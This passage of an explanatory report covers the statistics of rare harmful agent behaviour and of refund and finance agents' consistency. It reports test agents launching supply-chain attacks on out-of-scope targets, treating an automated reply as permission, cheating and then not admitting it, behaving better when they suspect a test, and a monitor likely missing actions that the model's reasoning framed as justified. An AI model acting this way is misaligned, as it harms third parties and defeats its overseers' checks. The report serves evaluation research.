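| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The rate for Mythos 5 is well outside the interval for all seven models together. The combined rate also depends on how many runs each model made. If all seven had made the same number of runs at these rates, the combined rate would have been 3.4%. The five models that did not misbehave in any run averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

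### A hundred simulated scenarios

The institute then built a test to repeat this kind of situation safely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be available by accident. A supply-chain attack here means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so the agents could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run.

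GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete simulated attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Many runs reached their turn limit partway through an attack, so Souly and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound for these scenarios.

The five runs of a scenario form a cluster, like the repeated runs on a GAIA question. The standard error of Astra's rate is therefore between 2.0 percentage points, if all 500 runs were independent, and 4.5 points, if all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result. Even with the larger error, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four standard errors, so luck is a very poor explanation for it. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is weaker evidence because that model ran on fewer scenarios. Zero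 attacks in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, which is almost GPT-5.6 Sol's rate.

Pooling scenarios hides differences between them, just as pooling models does. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions for those ten scenarios, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. After that, Astra completed the attack in 4 of 49 runs. This is the same 8.2% rate as in July, but it comes from far fewer runs, so the interval is wider (3.2% to 19.2%).

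Other scenarios can reverse the ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, on which Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. More runs of either test wouldn't settle which model is safer, because the tests measure behaviour in different situations.

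### What a clean test can miss

Suppose an agent does something harmful in a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs contain no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the action will not appear in 100 runs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 runs.

The same formula gives an upper bound after a clean test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

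p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no harmful runs in 100, the upper bound is about 3%.

A company whose agent makes 10,000 runs a week would see about 300 harmful runs a week at a rate of 3%, and about 100 at a rate of 1%. To have a 95% chance of no harmful runs in N runs of ordinary use, the company needs a rate below about 0.05/N. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes 3 ÷ (0.05/N) = 60N test runs with no harmful actions, or 600,000 for one week of use.

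The chance of catching a rare behaviour also depends on how the tester divides the runs among scenarios. Suppose the 1% arises because the agent always misbehaves in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. A test of 100 runs then misses the behaviour about 82% of the time if it has five runs on each of 20 randomly chosen scenarios, but about 37% of the time if it has one run on each of 100.

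UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends an evaluation when the estimates are precise or stable enough. For a rare behaviour, stability is a poor reason to stop, because the estimated rate can stay at 0% for the first 100 runs even if the true rate is above zero.

### Forecasting behaviour that no test has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a method that avoids the need for enormous tests. The researchers estimate the probability that a model will misbehave on each test query, called the query's elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it does. They then use the highest of these probabilities to estimate how the risk grows with the number of queries.

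If q is the elicitation probability, they convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. For the worst of n queries, this amounts to

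−ln q = c × n⁻ᵏ

where the fitted line determines c and k. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln q by the same factor.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor at each of the three tenfold steps from 1,000 queries to a million, it reaches 6 × 0.75³ ≈ 2.5, so the forecast for the worst query in a million is 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.3%. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

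The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. With a factor of 0.7 instead of 0.75, it would be 0.9%, and with 0.8, 0.08%. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be off by that much, so a forecast this far beyond the data could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also warns that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. And the method assumes that real queries will be of the same kinds as those in the test, so it can't predict what happens when people give the model a new kind of task.

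The probability of a rare harmful action is harder to estimate for an agent than for a single reply. A developer can calculate the probability that a model will produce a fixed piece of text, even if it is one in a million, by multiplying the model's token probabilities. This method doesn't work for an attack that an agent could carry out in many different ways over hundreds of steps. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability from repeated runs would take millions of runs.

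### Reading the outlier

Average scores are bad at revealing rare harmful runs. If reviewers rated the harm in 122 runs from 0 to 100, and one run scored 100 while the rest scored zero, the mean would be 0.8 and the median zero. Removing extreme values as probable glitches would delete the only harmful run.

Harmful actions may even raise a benchmark score, as in the flight-delay study, where rule-breaking programs ranked at the top. The institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they often failed to admit it.

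The institute's security team discovered the July incident when it noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. After its own agents broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

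The average rate of four incidents in 9.2 million, or about one in 2.3 million, is a poor guide to the risk because all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. A configuration error had connected the agents in those tests to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The rate under those conditions must have been far higher.

Scans at this scale still need human readers. If a reviewing model wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would produce about 920 false alarms alongside those four incidents. A reviewing model can also miss real cases. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in Anthropic's own incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning presented them as justified.

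Researchers can learn a lot from a single outlier. Järviniemi and colleagues took the most serious trajectory from July and stopped it just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They condensed everything up to that point into a summary, as the scaffold does in long runs, and restarted Mythos 5 from that summary many times with simulated tools. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

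With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. When asked directly at the same point, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Only an added section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs (interval 4% to 30%).

These restarts separate two probabilities that the original 122 runs had combined:

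P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(attack once there)

The first probability may be small, but the second was close to 1 until the researchers added the explicit prohibition. Someone who dismissed the July run as a sampling fluke would have missed this. A developer could reduce either probability, for instance by making sure the task has a permitted solution, or by blocking the final step regardless of the model's output.

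### When the model suspects a test

None of these rates can simply be multiplied by a model's number of users to estimate harm in ordinary use. Ordinary users don't run the model with the cyber classifiers off, and few set it a nearly impossible hacking challenge. The simulated tests also left out human supervision. In the ten scenarios where it misbehaved most, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Souly and colleagues found that it treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, whereas a person might have refused permission.

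Models may also behave differently because they notice that they are being tested, which can raise or lower the rate of harmful actions. An agent that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks, since Astra often pointed to flaws in the simulation. But some of those flaws were imaginary. In one run, Astra dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it counted only 63 characters. The belief that nothing was real may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

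Agents tend to behave better when they suspect that their conduct is being tested. In the restart experiment, six of the seven models often attacked, even though they said when asked that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. If so, the 3% upper bound that 100 clean runs would put on its attack rate would apply only when the model suspects a test.

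## Customer refunds and financial work: when variation has to be limited

A shop's refund agent may pay one customer and refuse another who sent the same request. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which differences between runs to prevent. In refunds and other financial work, a difference is signal if it changes what a customer receives, what the accounts show or what an auditor can confirm.

### Simulated customers

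*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of work and introduces pass^k to measure how dependably an agent does it. A language model plays the customer of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires. The researchers rewrote the customers' instructions until they were confident that each task had a single right outcome, so the agent has to arrive at the same refund however the conversation goes.

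The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the test measures whether an agent reaches the right result again when the customer words things differently.

In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its chance of solving a shop task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. That is poor, though well above the about 2% expected if every task had been equally hard.

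Researchers have since extended the benchmark. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which gives the customers different personas and has 218 tasks in four domains, including telehealth.

Scores on the original airline tasks need careful interpretation. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 solved 27 of the 50 tasks (54%), but other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50.

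### Reporting consistency beside success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, kept only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They ran 15 models on these and on GAIA, five times per task, and reported four properties besides the success rate:

- consistency between identical runs
- robustness, or how much success falls when a tool fails, its format changes or someone rewords the request
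- predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p(i) − 1)²

where p(i) is the share of runs that solve task i. It is 1 for a task the agent always or never solves, and 0 for one it solves half the time. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time gets 0.36. With only five runs the measure is somewhat generous, because an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2. And an agent that wrongly refused every refund would get a perfect 1, so the figure is useful only next to the success rate.

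The models span about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Over that period, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse on reworded instructions. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a financial error, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

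Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability required of an agent should depend on its autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself.

### A thousand identical requests

Suppose 1,000 customers make identical refund requests, and the shop's policy entitles all of them to a refund. An agent that approves 80% of these requests wrongly refuses 200 customers. If the shop always uses the agent's most common answer, all 1,000 get their money.

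If none of the customers is entitled to a refund, the agent wrongly approves 800 refunds. Always using its most common answer raises that to 1,000 and makes the agent perfectly consistent, whether that answer is right or wrong.

In practice some customers are eligible and some aren't. If a share e of them is eligible and the agent approves 80% of both groups, the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 is

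before: 200e + 800(1 − e)

after: 1,000(1 − e)

These are equal when e is one half, so forcing the common answer reduces errors only if most of the customers are eligible. The shop has to check a sample of cases against the policy to learn whether most are eligible, because it can't learn this from repeated runs.

A vote among five runs would have a weaker version of this effect, approving 94.2% of requests whether or not the customers are eligible.

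### When the variation itself does harm

All the harm in this example comes from wrong decisions, and a shop could reduce it by making the agent more accurate. But sometimes variation does harm even when no individual decision is wrong.

Suppose the policy lets the agent give a $10 voucher to a customer whose parcel arrived late, but doesn't require it, so either choice is acceptable. If the agent gives the voucher to 80% of customers with the same complaint, the other 20% have a fair grievance, because they missed out only by chance.

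Variation also gives customers a reason to keep asking. If an agent approves an ineligible request 20% of the time, a customer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting the money. Asking again wouldn't help if the agent always refused such requests, or if the shop saved the agent's first decision and applied it to every later request about the same order.

When steps in a task depend on each other, two acceptable answers can together produce a wrong result. A company may reasonably record a sale at the full price or after deducting the marketplace's commission. If its agent uses the full price for the first quarter and the price after commission for the second, the accounts will show a fall in revenue even if sales were steady.

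A retry can repeat a payment. Suppose the agent refunds $40, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. A payment system can recognise the second request as a repeat if both requests carry the same reference number. If the agent creates a new reference number for the retry, the customer gets $80.

A complete record of a decision can often help auditors more than a second run, even though they may want to see the decision reproduced. A log of the original prompt, tool results and actions shows what the agent did and on what evidence, whereas a rerun shows what it would do now.

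For much other work, only the average error matters. If an agent sends 5% of incoming emails to the wrong department, and each mistake takes up a minute of a colleague's time, the total time lost is the same whether or not a second run would misdirect the same emails. Random errors may even be less of a problem, since a customer who writes again will probably reach the right department.

### Repeatable and correct answers in finance

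Banks have a strong interest in reproducing decisions. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested how often models could reproduce their outputs. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing database queries and writing client messages in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, 480 runs in all. Outputs counted as identical only if the text matched exactly. The table gives the number of identical outputs at temperature zero.

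| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mistral Medium | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The evidence doesn't support the researchers' general conclusion that large models are inherently less consistent and that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Their largest size class contains only GPT-OSS-120B, which differs from the other models in more than size. For example, it reasons at length before it answers, which gives it more chances to diverge. A fairer test would compare several sizes from one family on the same server. Also, 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true match rate as low as 81%.

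The researchers acknowledge that the study also did not grade the answers for correctness. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared consistency with accuracy. Its March 2026 version covered seven models, three tasks and more than 4,700 runs. Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between consistent decisions and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. Small models repeated their decisions almost perfectly but were right only 20% to 42% of the time.

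The current version no longer reports this correlation. It also drops the investment portfolio task, one of the original three, because its totals and labels were inconsistent. That leaves 2,957 runs. The original result was weak evidence because the interval allows for a moderate relationship in either direction, and "accurate" meant matching labels that came with the invented cases.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In the suspicious-transactions task, the correct label was "dismiss" for 25 of the 50 alerts, "escalate" for 15 and "investigate" for 10. A program that dismissed every alert would be perfectly consistent but 50% accurate, and it would miss every case that needed escalating.

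Mehta found that disagreement between one agent's runs gives some warning of a wrong answer. This finding doesn't apply to comparisons between agents, because one agent can be consistently right while another is consistently wrong.

### The same decision by different steps

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined the actions behind repeated decisions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times. Half were transaction alerts, and half were faulty data records that the agent could fix, quarantine or escalate. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the same case.

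| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this measure can't fall below 33%, even if all three differ, so 45% is close to the minimum. The decisions were also less stable than 95% suggests. A case scores 67% when one run differs from the other two, so this must have happened in roughly one case in six or seven. Two runs of the same case would therefore differ about 10% to 12% of the time. At 10%, an auditor who replayed 20 decisions once each would have about a one-in-eight chance of matching all 20 original decisions.

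Many differences in the steps are harmless, but sometimes an agent makes a decision and doesn't carry it out. In older runs of the same kind of task, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash decided in all three runs to escalate a faulty record to a human, but called the tool to do so in only one. An agent using Qwen 2.5 7B decided to fix another record in all eight runs but didn't apply the fix in one of them. These examples are less certain than the newer results because the older software may have filled in a default decision when it couldn't read the agent's answer. The equivalent in a shop is an agent that tells every customer their refund is approved but sometimes doesn't send the money.

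Logs can also match when they are incomplete. In a separate test of 48 runs, all the repeated runs matched perfectly. Khatchadourian then deleted either the first tool call or all of them from every log, and the logs still matched perfectly. Comparing them with a second log, kept by the software that carried out the calls, revealed the deletion in all 48.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems.

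Article 15 doesn't require identical output. A credit-scoring system whose accuracy drops after an update may well break the rule. One that stays equally accurate from month to month seems to fit the wording even if it occasionally decides the same application differently, though its owner would have trouble explaining that to the applicant. Khatchadourian and Franco quote the Financial Stability Board, an international body, as calling for "consistent and traceable decision-making", and respond with controls that aim at identical text. Those controls are one way to comply, but they are stricter than the quoted words require.

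The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. An ordinary refund agent isn't on it. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

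### Controls at each layer

Hydari and Iqbal match each source of variation with a way to control it. They point out that no seed controls the business outcome, so a company has to measure the outcome over the whole process. The table lists the main controls for a refund agent.

| Control | What it limits | What it costs | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Different readings of the request or policy | Time to write them, and a longer prompt | Reasoning and actions within one reading |
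| Frozen context | Differences in policy text, memory and available tools | Information that may go out of date | The model's output and live tool results |
| Recorded tool results | Changes in databases and websites | Storage, and no use for live decisions | The model's output, including calls with no recording |
| Validated actions | Malformed or forbidden calls | Retries, and some legitimate requests blocked | The choice among all permitted calls |
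| Rules in ordinary code | The decision, once the facts are known | Programming, upkeep and poor handling of exceptions | The facts the agent supplies, and its wording |
| Protection against repeated side effects | A second payment for the same refund | A permanent record of each action | Whether the first payment was right |
| Human approval | Wrong actions that a reviewer can recognise | Staff time and delay | The agent's proposal and the reviewer's judgement |

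Clarifying an agent's instructions can show whether ambiguity caused the variation, and it helps most where common sense doesn't supply the rule. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have unusual rules about baggage and membership.

Freezing the context and replaying tool results mainly help with tests and investigations. A live agent has to see the current state of order A173, since a colleague may have refunded it a minute ago. A deterministic server also doesn't help a live agent much, because customers word their requests differently.

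Validation can confirm that an order exists, belongs to Kim and cost at least as much as the refund, but it can't detect that the agent chose A168 when Kim meant A173. In a sample of 36 failures by the GPT-4o agent on the shop tasks, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information, often when the agent had chosen the right tool.

Some teams use a second language model to approve each action. Khatchadourian tried two such systems on simulated banking tasks, and both completed fewer of the main tasks than a system with fixed checks alone. The outcomes of 47 of the 1,080 planned runs are unknown, which ruled out the planned statistical tests. The study also compared whole systems that recover from blocked actions in different ways, so it doesn't show that a model can't judge permissions well.

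Rules in code limit variation more than validation does, because a program makes the decision instead of the agent. The agent works out which item the customer means, and the program checks the delivery date, the price and earlier refunds. If those facts are in the database, the same request gets the same decision each time, rather than being approved in 80% of runs. If eligibility depends on whether a photograph shows a broken cup, decisions can still vary because the agent has to interpret the photograph.

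To prevent double payments, the program should derive the reference number from the order and the item before the agent acts. Two runs that word the refund differently, or split it into two payments, then still produce the same reference, so the payment system can reject the second request. A legitimate second refund on the same item will need an exception.

### Choosing how much to limit

The right amount of control depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how many answers are acceptable and whether anyone can check the result. The last two factors determine the method.

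| | Someone can check the result | Nobody can check it in time |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | Let runs vary, and act only on a result that passes | Put the rule in code where possible; otherwise send disputed cases to a person |
| Several acceptable answers | Let runs vary, and keep the best | Accept the variation, unless cases have to match |

When cases have to match, as with the vouchers or the quarterly accounts, someone should choose one of the acceptable answers as policy and apply it throughout. Where the table allows repeated runs, the agent should only make proposals.

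The consequence of a mistake and the chance of undoing it determine how much checking is worth paying for. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, L the loss that remains after any correction, and c the cost of a review. Human approval pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, the shop can't recover a mistaken payment, and a review costs $1.50. Reviewing then breaks even for a refund of $1.50/(0.02 × 0.8), or about $94. The shop could let the agent pay Kim's $40 refund automatically and have a person approve refunds above $94. If it could recover half of its mistaken payments, the threshold would double.

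The formula needs a reasonable estimate of p, which may not exist for rare disasters. Even after a hundred test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be 3%, which is far too high for an action that could empty an account. For such actions, the company should require approval every time or not give the agent the tool.

Different mistakes in the same task can also call for different controls. If a bank's agent escalates a harmless transaction alert, an employee loses some time closing it, but if the agent dismisses a serious alert, the money may be gone before anyone looks again. The bank can therefore let the agent escalate freely, even inconsistently, but allow it to dismiss an alert only when fixed rules permit it or a person agrees.
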